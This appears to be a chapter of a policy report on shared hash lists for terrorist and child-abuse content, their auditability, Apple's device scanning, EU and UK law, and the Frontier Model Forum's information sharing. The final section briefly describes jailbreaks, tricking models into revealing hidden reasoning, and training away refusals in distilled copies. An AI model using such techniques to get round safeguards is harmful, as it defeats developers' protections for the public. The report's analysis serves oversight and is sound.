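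This is weak evidence, mainly because GIFCT didn't publish how many hashes members checked or how many they found wrong. A company that checked 50 entries and one that checked 5,000 could both have reported no significant errors. The reviewers were also checking their own work. Errors were slightly more common among entries that another member had questioned. This small difference suggests that feedback finds some real mistakes but isn't very good at finding them.

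### The OnlyFans allegation

The errors so far look like accidents. But in February 2022 a group of adult performers alleged deliberate misuse in a federal lawsuit in California against Meta and the owners of OnlyFans, a subscription site. They claimed that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who used rival sites on a terrorism blacklist, so that social media platforms would suppress those performers' posts. The plaintiffs suspected that the blacklist was the GIFCT database.

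Meta and OnlyFans denied the claims, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for them. In November 2022 the judge denied Meta's early request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a lawsuit if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone paid a bribe or that any performer's picture was ever in the database.

Part of the dispute would have been easy to investigate. A performer could have given an independent checker her promotional photographs, and the checker could have hashed them and searched the database for matches. Such a search takes minutes, doesn't expose the other entries, and doesn't require the contributor's original, because the performer supplies the picture. If the search found no match, the checker would also need a log of deletions, because somebody could have added a hash and later deleted it. But GIFCT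 gives access only to its members, and those included the company that the performers were suing.

### How big an audit would have to be

An auditor can check the database as a whole with a fairly small random sample. Suppose the auditor draws *n* items at random, checks them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. With 3,000 items, the limit is where (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives a *p* of almost exactly 0.1%. (When the sample has no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.) One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

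At five minutes an item, 3,000 items would take one person 250 hours, or between six and seven working weeks. It would be sensible to have a second person judge each item separately, since GIFCT acknowledges that experts within a single company label the same material differently. That would double the hours. GIFCT spent $215,588 on the database and incident response together in 2025, so it could afford an audit, though the expense would be noticeable.

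Even if the check found no errors, about 400 of the 408,000 items could still be wrong. It would also very probably have missed the Rick Astley video, because a sample of 3,000 from the 370,000 distinct items in 2022 had less than a 1% chance of including any particular video.

The bigger difficulty is that some of the originals no longer exist. Companies eventually delete their copies of removed posts, in line with privacy law, but the hash normally stays. GIFCT found in 2022 that members no longer had the originals for "a small percentage" of the hashes they reviewed.

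Even a small percentage of missing originals makes the audit much less precise. If 150 of the 3,000 sampled items, or 5%, have no surviving original and the other 2,850 are all correct, the auditor can say that the error rate is below about 0.11% among items that can still be checked. For the whole database, the auditor can only say that it is below roughly 5.1%, because every item without an original might be wrong. That is nearly fifty times the limit the audit was meant to establish, and a larger sample wouldn't help, because about 5% of the new items would also lack originals.

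The missing items probably differ from the rest, because older entries are more likely to have lost their originals, and the oldest date from before GIFCT had published any inclusion criteria. Deleting every hash without an original, as one member did in 2022, makes the remaining list easier to audit, but it also prevents anyone from learning how accurate the old list was and may let genuine propaganda back onto members' services.

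There are two ways around this. An auditor could check new entries within weeks of their arrival, while the contributor still has the file. Or the auditor could sample matches instead of entries, because a match means a user has just uploaded a copy that someone can look at, even if the original is gone. Sampling matches would also give the most weight to the entries that affect the most people, so a sample of a few thousand would have been much more likely to catch a pop video that kept being uploaded. It would miss hashes that never match, but those don't lead to any removals.

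### What NCMEC and the IWF could show

The child-abuse lists have had closer outside scrutiny. NCMEC hired Concentrix, an outsourcing company, to examine the images and videos behind its list, and reported that 99.99% of them met the US federal definition of child sexual abuse material. No published check of the GIFCT database has examined the underlying material.

The IWF relies on periodic inspections by a team of outside experts, and has brought in a retired High Court judge to lead them. The inspectors study how its analysts work and make decisions. This shows less about error rates than checking every file would, but more about whether the analysts follow the rules when nobody is watching.

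NCMEC and the IWF paid for or arranged these checks themselves, so the checks were not fully independent. But both organisations can lawfully hold the images they list, so they can show them to an inspector. GIFCT never receives the files. Keeping them would create a large private archive of terrorist videos, with legal and security risks, and GIFCT presents the lack of an archive as a privacy protection. It also means that nobody can check the list from one place.

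Terrorist content would be harder to audit, even with access to every file. Labels such as "glorification" depend so much on judgement that a 1% error rate found by an auditor might consist mostly of disagreements over how to apply them.

### Who advised GIFCT to allow checks

GIFCT has known about this gap for years. It commissioned *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which kept editorial control and made 47 recommendations. The assessment drew on talks with the member companies and about 40 other individuals and organisations. It looked mainly at what GIFCT should do in future and did not examine individual hashes.

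It recommended that a person review material before a company adds the hash, and that governments not be able to add hashes directly. It also recommended that companies using the database to moderate content have a working appeals process. GIFCT, it said, should look into third-party reviews of whether hashes fit the criteria, and develop a way to give researchers access to the hashes and the content behind them.

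In its December 2022 update, GIFCT listed two of the 47 recommendations as completed that year, both about writing human rights commitments into its policies, and 21 more as in progress. The update omits the other 24, perhaps because GIFCT had finished some of them earlier. The omitted recommendations include third-party reviews and researcher access. BSR had also asked GIFCT to publish the minutes of its board and advisory committee. GIFCT replied that the board, the committee and the staff now shared minutes with one another, which did not make them public.

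Allison-Hope and colleagues wanted oversight to grow "alongside" any extension of the database's content, but GIFCT widened its criteria first. *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021) described GIFCT's review of its inclusion criteria as in line with BSR's advice to define extremist content by behaviour as well as by group, and promised an account of the first additions within about a week. The wider criteria were in force by the end of 2022. By then, GIFCT had improved oversight by publishing more detailed statistics and completing the handover from Meta, but outsiders could see no more of the database's contents than before.

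The researchers at START, who had submitted one of the 2021 proposals on the criteria, later worked with GIFCT on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT committed to implementing recommendations throughout 2025. Its annual report for that year doesn't list which ones it adopted. The report mentions an independent review of GIFCT's incident-response policies but no outside check of the hashes.

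GIFCT now publishes less about government requests. In 2022 it stated that no government had formally asked it for data or access over the previous year. Its report for 2023 still had a section on law-enforcement requests (GIFCT, 2024), but its report for 2025 does not. The 2022 statement covered only requests to GIFCT itself, so it left out requests made indirectly through a member company, which CDT had warned about in 2016.

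Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* is more favorable. It credits GIFCT and the Tech Coalition, a similar child-safety body, with human rights reviews, advisory bodies, regular reporting and a commitment to independent oversight. GIFCT has done more of this than many industry groups, and it published BSR's assessment in full. But advisers who can't see the hashes can comment only on the procedures for adding them.

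BSR, advising the Tech Coalition on another sharing programme, warned that disclosure could help wrongdoers manipulate the system, expose companies to lawsuits and attract governments that want users' data. It suggested showing some information only to a selected group. This approach would address most of the objections to an audit, since an auditor can publish an error rate without publishing the list. BSR also recommended investigating third-party audits and access for trusted researchers once that programme was better established, which suggests that the terrorist-content database, running since 2017, could consider them now.

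### The board and its advisers

The founding companies still hold most of the power. BSR concluded in 2021 that a board of four founders was not sustainable, and suggested that GIFCT consider sharing decisions with people from outside the industry within two years. In 2024 GIFCT changed its rules to let members elect up to two more companies to the board, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. GIFCT says this reflects BSR's recommendations. The change loosens the founders' control, but technology companies still hold all the votes. GIFCT also began charging compulsory membership fees in 2025, which may in time make it less dependent on the board members who provide its operating budget.

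X, which had co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, ended its membership in 2025 to concentrate on its internal safety work, according to GIFCT. Under the procedure GIFCT described in 2022, the company that added a hash is responsible for re-examining and removing it. GIFCT doesn't explain who now maintains the hashes that Twitter contributed, or any from the five non-member companies that lost their access in 2022. If a member disputes one of those hashes, there may be nobody left who has both the original content and the authority to correct the entry.

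The advisory committee has asked for more influence. In the 2025 report its chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote that the committee was "unanimous in its call for more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and the board, which suggests that members found the existing exchanges inadequate. GIFCT's *Governance* links to the committee's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 and to only one response from the board, although BSR had recommended a system of formal replies.

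Russell, the head of the advisory committee, wrote that defining GIFCT's remit more narrowly would be tempting but an "abrogation of responsibility" when new threats combined extremism with child abuse, sextortion and suicide. This is a serious argument, because some groups do combine them. But the committee was the body best placed to resist expansion, and its advisers were not asking for a smaller database, so it can't be relied on to limit the database's growth.

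On 18 November 2026 GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council. GIFCT (2026) described the change as a move towards a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model" and said the board, by then accountable to 44 member companies, would gain another elected seat. The description does not mention access to the hashes.

GIFCT's published list of the old committee's members had meanwhile shrunk. In August 2026 GIFCT listed ten civil-society advisers on its website, alongside six governments, the European Union and a UN counterterrorism body. In a November version, on its *Governance* page, it listed three advisers and the same eight official members, but still stated that civil society made up the majority. GIFCT gave no reason for the shorter list, which may have been published while the committee was being replaced.

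## 2021 to 2026: scanning on phones, legal duties and new kinds of content

Until 2021, companies matched hashes on their own servers, after a user had uploaded something. That August, Apple announced that iPhones would do part of the matching. Before a photo was uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, the phone would compare it with hashes of known child-abuse images. People had mostly argued about what was on hash lists, but now they also argued about whether a company should run the search on a user's own device.

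### Apple's design

Apple (2021) set out the steps in a security review:

1. Apple collects hash lists from at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and discards any hash that comes from only one country.
2. It encrypts the result and ships it inside the operating system. Every user in the world gets the same list.
3. When a photo is about to go to iCloud, the phone computes its NeuralHash and checks it against the encrypted list. The phone cannot tell whether the photo matched. It attaches the result to the upload in an encrypted "safety voucher".
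4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only when an account passes a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Phones also send some fake vouchers, so that Apple cannot count the matches in an account below the threshold.
5. A human reviewer looks at low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

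The 30-match threshold guarded against accidental matches. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's hashes and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times the rate it measured, though Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. At the assumed rate, somebody with 100,000 photos would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false match, so a system that acted on single matches would have flagged many innocent people. If false matches are independent, the chance of 30 in one account is below one in a trillion, even for a library of five million photos.

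False matches may not be independent, because people take bursts of photos. If the hash of one photo happens to be close to a listed hash, the hashes of the next ten shots of the same scene may be too. The human reviewer would then have to catch the mistake.

A threshold also doesn't protect against a list that somebody has deliberately filled with the wrong pictures. 9to5Mac (2021) gave the example of a repressive government supplying the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square, which China censors. A dissident could easily have 30 pictures of that kind. Under Apple's design, the government would need to get each picture onto the lists of organisations in two countries, and the reviewer would still see that the pictures didn't show child abuse. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's argument that a government would also have to tell the reviewers which pictures to flag, and then coerce them into doing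 it.

Apple added part of this protection under pressure. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple had originally named only NCMEC as a source, and it published the threshold after the first round of complaints.

Apple also planned to publish a short code for each version of the list, so that users could confirm that their phones held the standard one and an auditor could verify that Apple had built it only from the overlap between the organisations' lists. GIFCT, by contrast, allows no outside audit. But Apple's auditor would have seen only the hashes, not the images behind them. And if child-safety organisations copy entries from one another, a picture's presence on two lists may reflect only one person's judgement.

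### The promise and the objections

In its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple made an unusually plain promise about government demands to add other images to the list: "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". EFF, a US digital-rights group, joined CDT and more than 90 other organisations in asking Apple to drop the plan anyway, because they feared that governments would use it to censor lawful speech.

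In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 colleagues made the most detailed case against scanning on users' devices. The group, which included the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, accepted that Apple had used some of the best people in the field but argued that it had still failed to produce a trustworthy design.

They argue that scanning could easily expand, since a policy decision would be enough to extend the search beyond abuse images and a software update would be enough to extend it beyond still pictures. The EU, the UK and Australia already have laws that let them make companies retarget existing scanning tools, so a company may not be able to keep refusing. BT had faced a similar problem in the Newzbin2 case, where it was hard to argue that blocking was impossible because Cleanfeed already existed.

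They also predicted that courts might first order phones to block intimate images shared without consent, and that copyright owners might then sue to have their material blocked. NCMEC also looks for missing children, so somebody would probably propose adding face recognition. They expected governments outside the richer democracies to target political activists and LGBTQ+ content. A secret list would also give foreign intelligence services a strong reason to infiltrate the organisations that compile it.

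The objection to where the scanning happens is stronger as a warning about later versions than as a description of the 2021 plan. Apple's software would have checked only photos on their way to Apple's servers, where other companies already scanned customers' pictures, and a user could avoid it by turning iCloud Photos off. But an update could let software on a phone search notes and pictures that its owner never meant to send to anyone, which a server would not receive. Abelson and colleagues point to EncroChat, a messaging service used by drug dealers, which French and Dutch police took over by subverting its update server.

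### Apple changes its mind

Nobody can test these predictions on Apple's system, because Apple never launched it. The company paused the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023, Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety campaign Heat Initiative, asked Apple to revive it.

Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the company had found the plan impossible to carry out without endangering users' security and privacy (Apple, 2023). He wrote that scanning for one type of content would create "the potential for a slippery slope of unintended consequences". He said it could create a desire to search other messaging systems and other kinds of material, and that a design made for one government could lead other countries to require their own versions. He also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to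 look for political activity.

In 2021 Apple had answered that question with four safeguards: two jurisdictions, one worldwide list, published codes and human review. The letter doesn't explain which of these had failed or report that any government had asked for an addition. Apple also sells its phones partly on privacy, so it had commercial reasons to prefer this conclusion. The letter is good evidence that Apple lost confidence in safeguards it had every reason to defend, but much weaker evidence that the list would have widened. By then companies had checked uploads against NCMEC's hashes for more than a decade, and no public evidence shows political pictures entering that list.

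Meanwhile Apple expanded a different feature, Communication Safety, with much less trouble. It began as a warning about nude images in the Messages app, and parents had to switch it on. By the 2023 letter, two years later, Apple had turned it on by default for all children's accounts, extended it to video and several other apps, and offered a related warning to adults. Despite this expansion, the software does not report anyone to Apple or the police.

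### Europol's request

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation on child abuse that went further than Apple's plan. Under the proposal, authorities could order services to scan private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company would have to scan those messages on the user's device before encrypting them.

Weeks later, in July, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, met Monique Pariat, the Commission's senior official for home affairs. Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023) obtained the minutes through a freedom-of-information request and reported on them in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation*. Europol wanted unfiltered access to the data that scanning would produce and wanted the detection technology used for other crimes. Techdirt's *Europol Tells EU Commission*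 quotes the report as saying that Europol asked for the data without boundaries. Experts told the reporters that Europol probably wanted the data to train its own algorithms.

The timing fits that explanation. Computer Weekly reports that Europol had built AI models earlier but never deployed them, because it had no legal mandate to develop and use AI in criminal investigations. The EU widened Europol's mandate in June 2022, a month before the meeting.

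This is the clearest documented request to use a child-protection scanner for other purposes. Abelson and colleagues cite a 2020 Council resolution that already mentioned terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse, so the interest was not entirely new. The request concerned software that recognises new material, which developers can retrain to detect drugs or weapons without a list of known files. But it remained a request, and four years later the reported negotiations still concern only child sexual abuse.

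The meeting was private and its minutes became news 14 months later, so the public would have found out late if the Commission had agreed. A separate complaint to the European Ombudsman (2025) concerned Europol's exchanges with the Commission about the regulation. Europol had released parts of several documents and withheld others, citing public security among other reasons.

### A temporary law that keeps coming back

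EU privacy law normally forbids messaging services from searching private communications. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let companies voluntarily search for child-abuse material while legislators worked on permanent rules. Legislators extended the exemption once, then let it lapse on 3 April 2026.

CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that Parliament approved an amended version of the rules on 9 July and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, accepted it on 23 July, allowing voluntary detection to resume. The rules cover known and new abuse material as well as grooming, and last until 3 April 2028. Parliament's version excludes messages with end-to-end encryption. The vote record from the Council of the EU (2026) shows that Hungary voted against the rules and Belgium abstained.

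An expiry date is a standard remedy for function creep, and here it partly worked. The exemption lapsed for more than three months, and Parliament obtained a protection for encrypted messages before reviving it. But the deadline also created pressure to pass something quickly. France recorded "serious concern" about the encryption exclusion but voted for the text so that reports could resume. In the same statement, France welcomed the wider range of content that companies could now detect.

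The Council added that accepting the exclusion in a temporary law did not commit it to the same position in the permanent one.

### The permanent law in December 2026

Both Parliament and the Council have rejected the Commission's original plan to scan encrypted messages. They still disagree about unencrypted messages, where the compulsory option is less intrusive than the voluntary one, contrary to the usual assumption.

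The Council wants to remove compulsory scanning orders and make the voluntary exemption permanent. Parliament wants to keep compulsory orders but limit them to particular suspects and known material, and require a judge's permission. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, adds that Parliament would let companies search voluntarily only for images in a new EU Centre's database, and only after connecting to it.

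Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan under the voluntary rules. Their software checks the messages of people who aren't suspected of anything, so a compulsory order against one suspect would affect far fewer people. The Council worries that narrower searches would find less, and has insisted that detections should not fall below the present level. Negotiators discussed a compromise that would let orders cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. This could mean almost anything from one account to a whole messaging function.

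The sixth round of political talks, in late September, produced a deal on the EU Centre but none on private messages. The Centre would be able to search publicly accessible content for known and new abuse material. A public body would therefore keep the list, which should make it easier to hold someone responsible for the entries but would also bring the list closer to governments that might want to extend it.

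By late November the negotiators were stuck. According to a classified German diplomatic letter described in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argued that Parliament was holding firm because courts would strike down any law that allowed mass surveillance.

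The latest dispute concerns the protection Parliament won in July. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland proposed removing the explicit exclusion of encrypted messages from the permanent voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan on users' devices, the method both institutions had rejected. Negotiators were also considering combining permanent voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders. The campaigner Konstantin Macher called it ridiculous to resolve a choice between two kinds of scanning by adopting both.

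Ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December and planned to finish on 8 December. They had no agreement when Reuter wrote.

These changes would expand who gets searched, on what device and for how long, without adding terrorism or copyright to a list. An auditor who examined only the hashes would miss all of this expansion.

### Ofcom adds two harms

The UK regulator Ofcom has moved towards making hash matching a legal duty. In its first codes under the Online Safety Act 2023, which took effect in March 2025, Ofcom told certain services to check publicly shared images against child-abuse hashes. Companies may protect users in other ways, but those that follow the codes count as complying with the law. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, so following the codes is the safe choice for most firms.

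In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent. In February 2026, after a scandal over sexualised AI images, Ofcom said it would bring its decision on intimate images forward to May.

This extension was argued for openly, and a public consultation on it ran until October 2025, so it fits Koops's definition of function creep poorly. In the terms used for the ivory charity, it combined technique reuse with compulsory adoption. It also went further than the EU's terrorist-content regulation, which bars authorities from requiring automated tools.

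Ofcom's proposal treated child-abuse images, intimate images and terrorist content alike, although a hash can establish more about some of them than others. Context rarely matters for child-abuse photographs but often matters for terrorist videos, and whether sharing an intimate image is abusive depends on the consent of the person in it, which the pixels can't show. The case for a duty is therefore strongest for child abuse, reasonable for intimate images if the person depicted has asked for removal, and weakest for terrorism. A company that relied on the GIFCT database to meet the terrorism duty would be using, under threat of a fine, a list that no outsider can examine. The final rules may differ from the proposal, but changing the rules for companies that receive hashes can't solve this problem, because somebody would have to inspect the list itself.

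### When the victim supplies the hash

Abelson and colleagues expected intimate images to be among the next targets for scanning. This happened within two months of their report, but through a service that many opponents of function creep accept.

The British charity SWGfL launched StopNCII in December 2021, with support from Meta. Adults who fear that someone will share an intimate picture of them can select it on their own phone or computer. The software computes a hash of the picture, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies then look for matching uploads and remove those that break their rules. In February 2023, NCMEC opened a similar service, Take It Down, for people who were under 18 when the picture was taken.

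Both reuse the matching technique, and neither changed an older list. They differ from the GIFCT database mainly in that the person pictured, who has the most to lose, decides what goes in. In GIFCT's database, a company adds a stranger's video and the people in it have no say. The person pictured knows what the image shows and whether she agreed to its circulation, and a moderator usually can't establish whether she agreed. She can also withdraw the request later.

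This arrangement limits growth quite well. A government that wanted to suppress photographs of a protest would get little help from a list of pictures that people submit of themselves, provided the service can keep out pictures of anyone else.

That proviso is a difficulty because nobody at StopNCII sees the picture, so nobody there can confirm that it is intimate or that the person submitting it appears in it. A politician could hash an embarrassing but ordinary news photograph. The company that finds a match would then have to look at the photograph and refuse to remove it, which is the same step that small, overworked services have an incentive to skip. Protecting the victim's privacy conflicts with outside scrutiny of the list more directly here than it does for terrorist videos.

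The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name. Digital-rights groups that supported help for victims objected that the law did too little to deter false requests. President Trump had told Congress that March that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. He was probably joking, but the remark illustrated the critics' concern.

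### From files to people

Companies now share more than hashes of pictures. In October 2025, the Global Network Initiative described a rapid move to "signal sharing", which can include web addresses, usernames and other identifiers. Some financial institutions have begun exploring ways to contribute signals about fraud and child exploitation. The organisation warned that this could lead to scope creep, but one participant in its discussion thought that refusing to use such systems probably posed greater human rights risks than using them.

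Wrongly listing a username can have wider effects than wrongly listing a photograph's hash. Other services may distrust everything the person does, including things nobody has examined, rather than just block one photograph.

Meta tried something similar within its own services. Hannah Byrne, who worked on its policies for dangerous organisations from September 2021, described the project in The Intercept's *She Joined Facebook to Fight Terror*. Meta's child-safety team had built automated alarms for adults who might be approaching children inappropriately. The alarms had some success but also flagged coaches and teachers. The counterterrorism team then worked on a "Malicious Actor Framework" that would find people who might be dangerous, using signals such as words in their profiles and past membership of banned groups. According to Byrne, Meta wanted to identify likely sympathisers before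 they did anything.

Meta confirmed that the framework existed and was unfinished, but denied that it was predictive. If Byrne's account is right, a technique moved from child protection to terrorism inside one company without any public decision. That would match Koops's definition better than most of the changes to hash lists do, though the evidence is largely one former employee's account and some screenshots.

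### Whose terrorists?

Byrne's account also shows how foreign policy can enter a company's rules. Meta keeps its own list of dangerous organisations, separate from any shared hash list. It bans these groups from its services and restricts praise for them. A version that The Intercept obtained in 2021 took many names directly from US government lists, and its entries were disproportionately Muslim, Arab and southeast Asian. National governments are exempt. Byrne recalled Syrian colleagues asking why the company restricted groups fighting President Assad while exempting his government, which had gassed civilians.

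In early 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Meta relaxed its ban on praise for the Azov Battalion, a Ukrainian unit with neo-Nazi origins. Byrne estimated that the change took no more than two weeks. She suspected that the decision was political and meant to support the US-backed war effort, though she had not seen the deliberations. Meta maintains that the unit has reformed. Either way, a company that had hashed Azov's videos under the old rule would have needed to find those entries again when the rule changed.

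The Gaza war, which began with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, brought arguments of this kind inside GIFCT. The United States, the EU and the UK all designate Hamas as a terrorist organisation, but the UN Security Council does not, so the group's material does not automatically qualify for the database. GIFCT's behavioural criteria require the producer to be "a non-governmental entity", and Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007, so companies could reasonably disagree about whether its armed wing qualifies.

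Mistakes in either direction did serious harm. Hamas filmed killings and kidnappings, and few services would knowingly host that footage. But Palestinians and reporters were also posting footage of the war. An assessment that Meta commissioned in 2022 had already found that overenforcement of its dangerous-organisations policy contributed to violations of Palestinian users' rights. Outsiders can't tell how GIFCT's members have resolved these questions in practice.

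### The designations of 2025

Governments then widened what they treated as terrorism. In February 2025 the US State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, including the Sinaloa Cartel and the gang Tren de Aragua. In September President Trump signed an order describing antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a domestic terrorist organisation, and in November the State Department designated four left-wing groups in Europe. In July 2025 the UK banned Palestine Action, a protest group whose members had broken into an air force base and sprayed paint on aircraft. Supporting the group became a terrorism offence, and police arrested more than 2,000 people over the following months, many for holding signs.

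No public evidence shows that material from any of these groups entered a shared hash list because of the designations. GIFCT's written criteria would keep most of it out. None of the groups is on the UN terrorist list that GIFCT uses. The behavioural criteria require a "core hate-based ideology", which cartel videos generally lack because cartels kill for money and territory. A Palestine Action banner would also be hard to include, since the rule requires advocacy of violence in support of such an ideology. A cartel's own film of a massacre might enter as footage of a "mass violence event", but that was already possible before 2025.

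The lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring, because evidence would be hard to find. But the new designations are also more likely to take effect elsewhere. Meta, for example, already banned cartels under its own list, which largely follows American designations.

The British case shows how banning an organisation can widen the range of content subject to matching, an effect that Ofcom's proposal would strengthen. UK law defines terrorist content partly by reference to banned organisations, so when ministers ban a group and Parliament approves, posts supporting it can become illegal as soon as the ban takes effect. A duty to match terrorist content would then cover more material without being amended. The people who compile a hash list would still decide whether to include a particular poster.

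In February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban on Palestine Action was unlawful, but left it in force while the government appealed. A court can quash a ban with one order, but to remove the hashes a company had made under that ban, someone would have to know which entries they were.

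## 2023 to 2026: shared safety channels and cutoffs for AI agents

AI developers now have an industry body that resembles GIFCT. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The members compete but share information about dangers involving their most advanced models, so far mainly warnings and methods. A cutoff for AI agents would go further, because one decision would take effect at many services.

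### What the companies agreed to share

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.
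- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about "potential threat actors" as well as about methods of attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

The announcement called the sharing "narrowly scoped" and limited it to member firms. The stated purpose was to manage risks to national security and public safety.

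An error in the second category could do more harm to outsiders than an error in the other two, because a "potential threat actor" is a person or organisation that may be innocent, while a description of a jailbreak needn't name anybody.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, adds limits on how recipients may use shared information. It allows nine uses, including threat detection, model evaluations and safety research, and repeatedly restricts them to safety and security. GIFCT, by contrast, lets its members decide what to do after a match. On paper, the Forum has a better defence against consequence expansion, though the brief doesn't explain who checks that members obey the limits.

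Outsiders know little about how the agreement works in practice. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The update gave no numbers, whereas GIFCT at least publishes yearly totals.

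In 2021, Chris Meserole, now the Forum's executive director, and Daniel Byman recommended appeals and independent audits for the GIFCT database. The Forum's descriptions of its agreement mention neither. Sharing information about jailbreaks doesn't require an appeals process, but a company that members wrongly regard as a threat might need one.

The February update also announced a plan for the Forum to try sharing with other AI developers, and the May brief added that the Forum was exploring "appropriate information sharing" with governments. Either change would leave the three categories as they are but increase the number of organisations that could act on a mistaken entry.

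### Copying a model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. The "student" model picks up much of what a larger "teacher" can do, at far lower cost. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions.

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models without permission. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributes the account to people familiar with the matter and says the effort targets attempts that violate the companies' terms of service.

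The Frontier Model Forum's descriptions of the agreement don't mention distillation. Six weeks before Bloomberg's report, the Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* called unauthorised distillation a growing concern for safety and security but did not place it in any of the three categories. The May brief, published five weeks after Bloomberg's report, repeated the same categories.

The closest match is the category of threats, which covers "unauthorized access". In a joint advisory on copying by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe conduct that would fit. They report that the firms used proxies to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. A firm that disguises its location to get past a ban has plainly gained unauthorized access. A paying customer who later trains a model on the answers is a harder case, because the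 provider allowed the access and the customer broke the contract afterwards.

Tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, which the Forum describes as one of the most urgent forms of distillation, could also count as exploiting a vulnerability. So the original wording can cover much of the reported activity without amendment. But the 2025 announcement gave biological weapons and cyberattacks as examples, so a reader could easily have missed that it might also cover copying by competitors.

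There is a serious safety argument for including it. A copied model gains the original's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model for anyone to download, the original developer can't monitor how people use it, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that users can cheaply train away any remaining refusals. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation.

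The commercial reading starts from the Forum's brief, which separates authorised from adversarial distillation largely by whether the developer allowed it. But the danger comes from missing safeguards, and a licensee could release a copy without any, while an unlicensed copier could add good ones. The agencies' advisory also discusses business losses at length, describing the copiers' savings and shorter development times, and a threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

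Suppose a competitor trains a customer-service chatbot on answers from another company's model and runs it behind strong filters. If the Forum's members shared that competitor's account details, they would mainly be protecting their business. If they ignored it and pursued only copiers who released powerful models without safeguards, the safety explanation would be much more convincing. The Forum's published updates contain no examples that would show which explanation is right.

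Members probably want both to prevent misuse and to hold back competitors. The rule that they may use information only for safety and security does little to separate these motives, because closing one account can serve both.

### Antitrust law as a limit

The cooperation may also be more modest than it sounds. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that members took a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about identifying distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which is about detection. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, has therefore limited the Forum's activity.

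A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would loosen that limit. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information or help one another against six kinds of AI risk. These include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and offensive cyber weapons, certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. The bill explicitly includes distillation, but only when China, Russia, North Korea or Iran carries it out in a way that significantly threatens national security. A French start-up that copied an American model would presumably fall outside that category.

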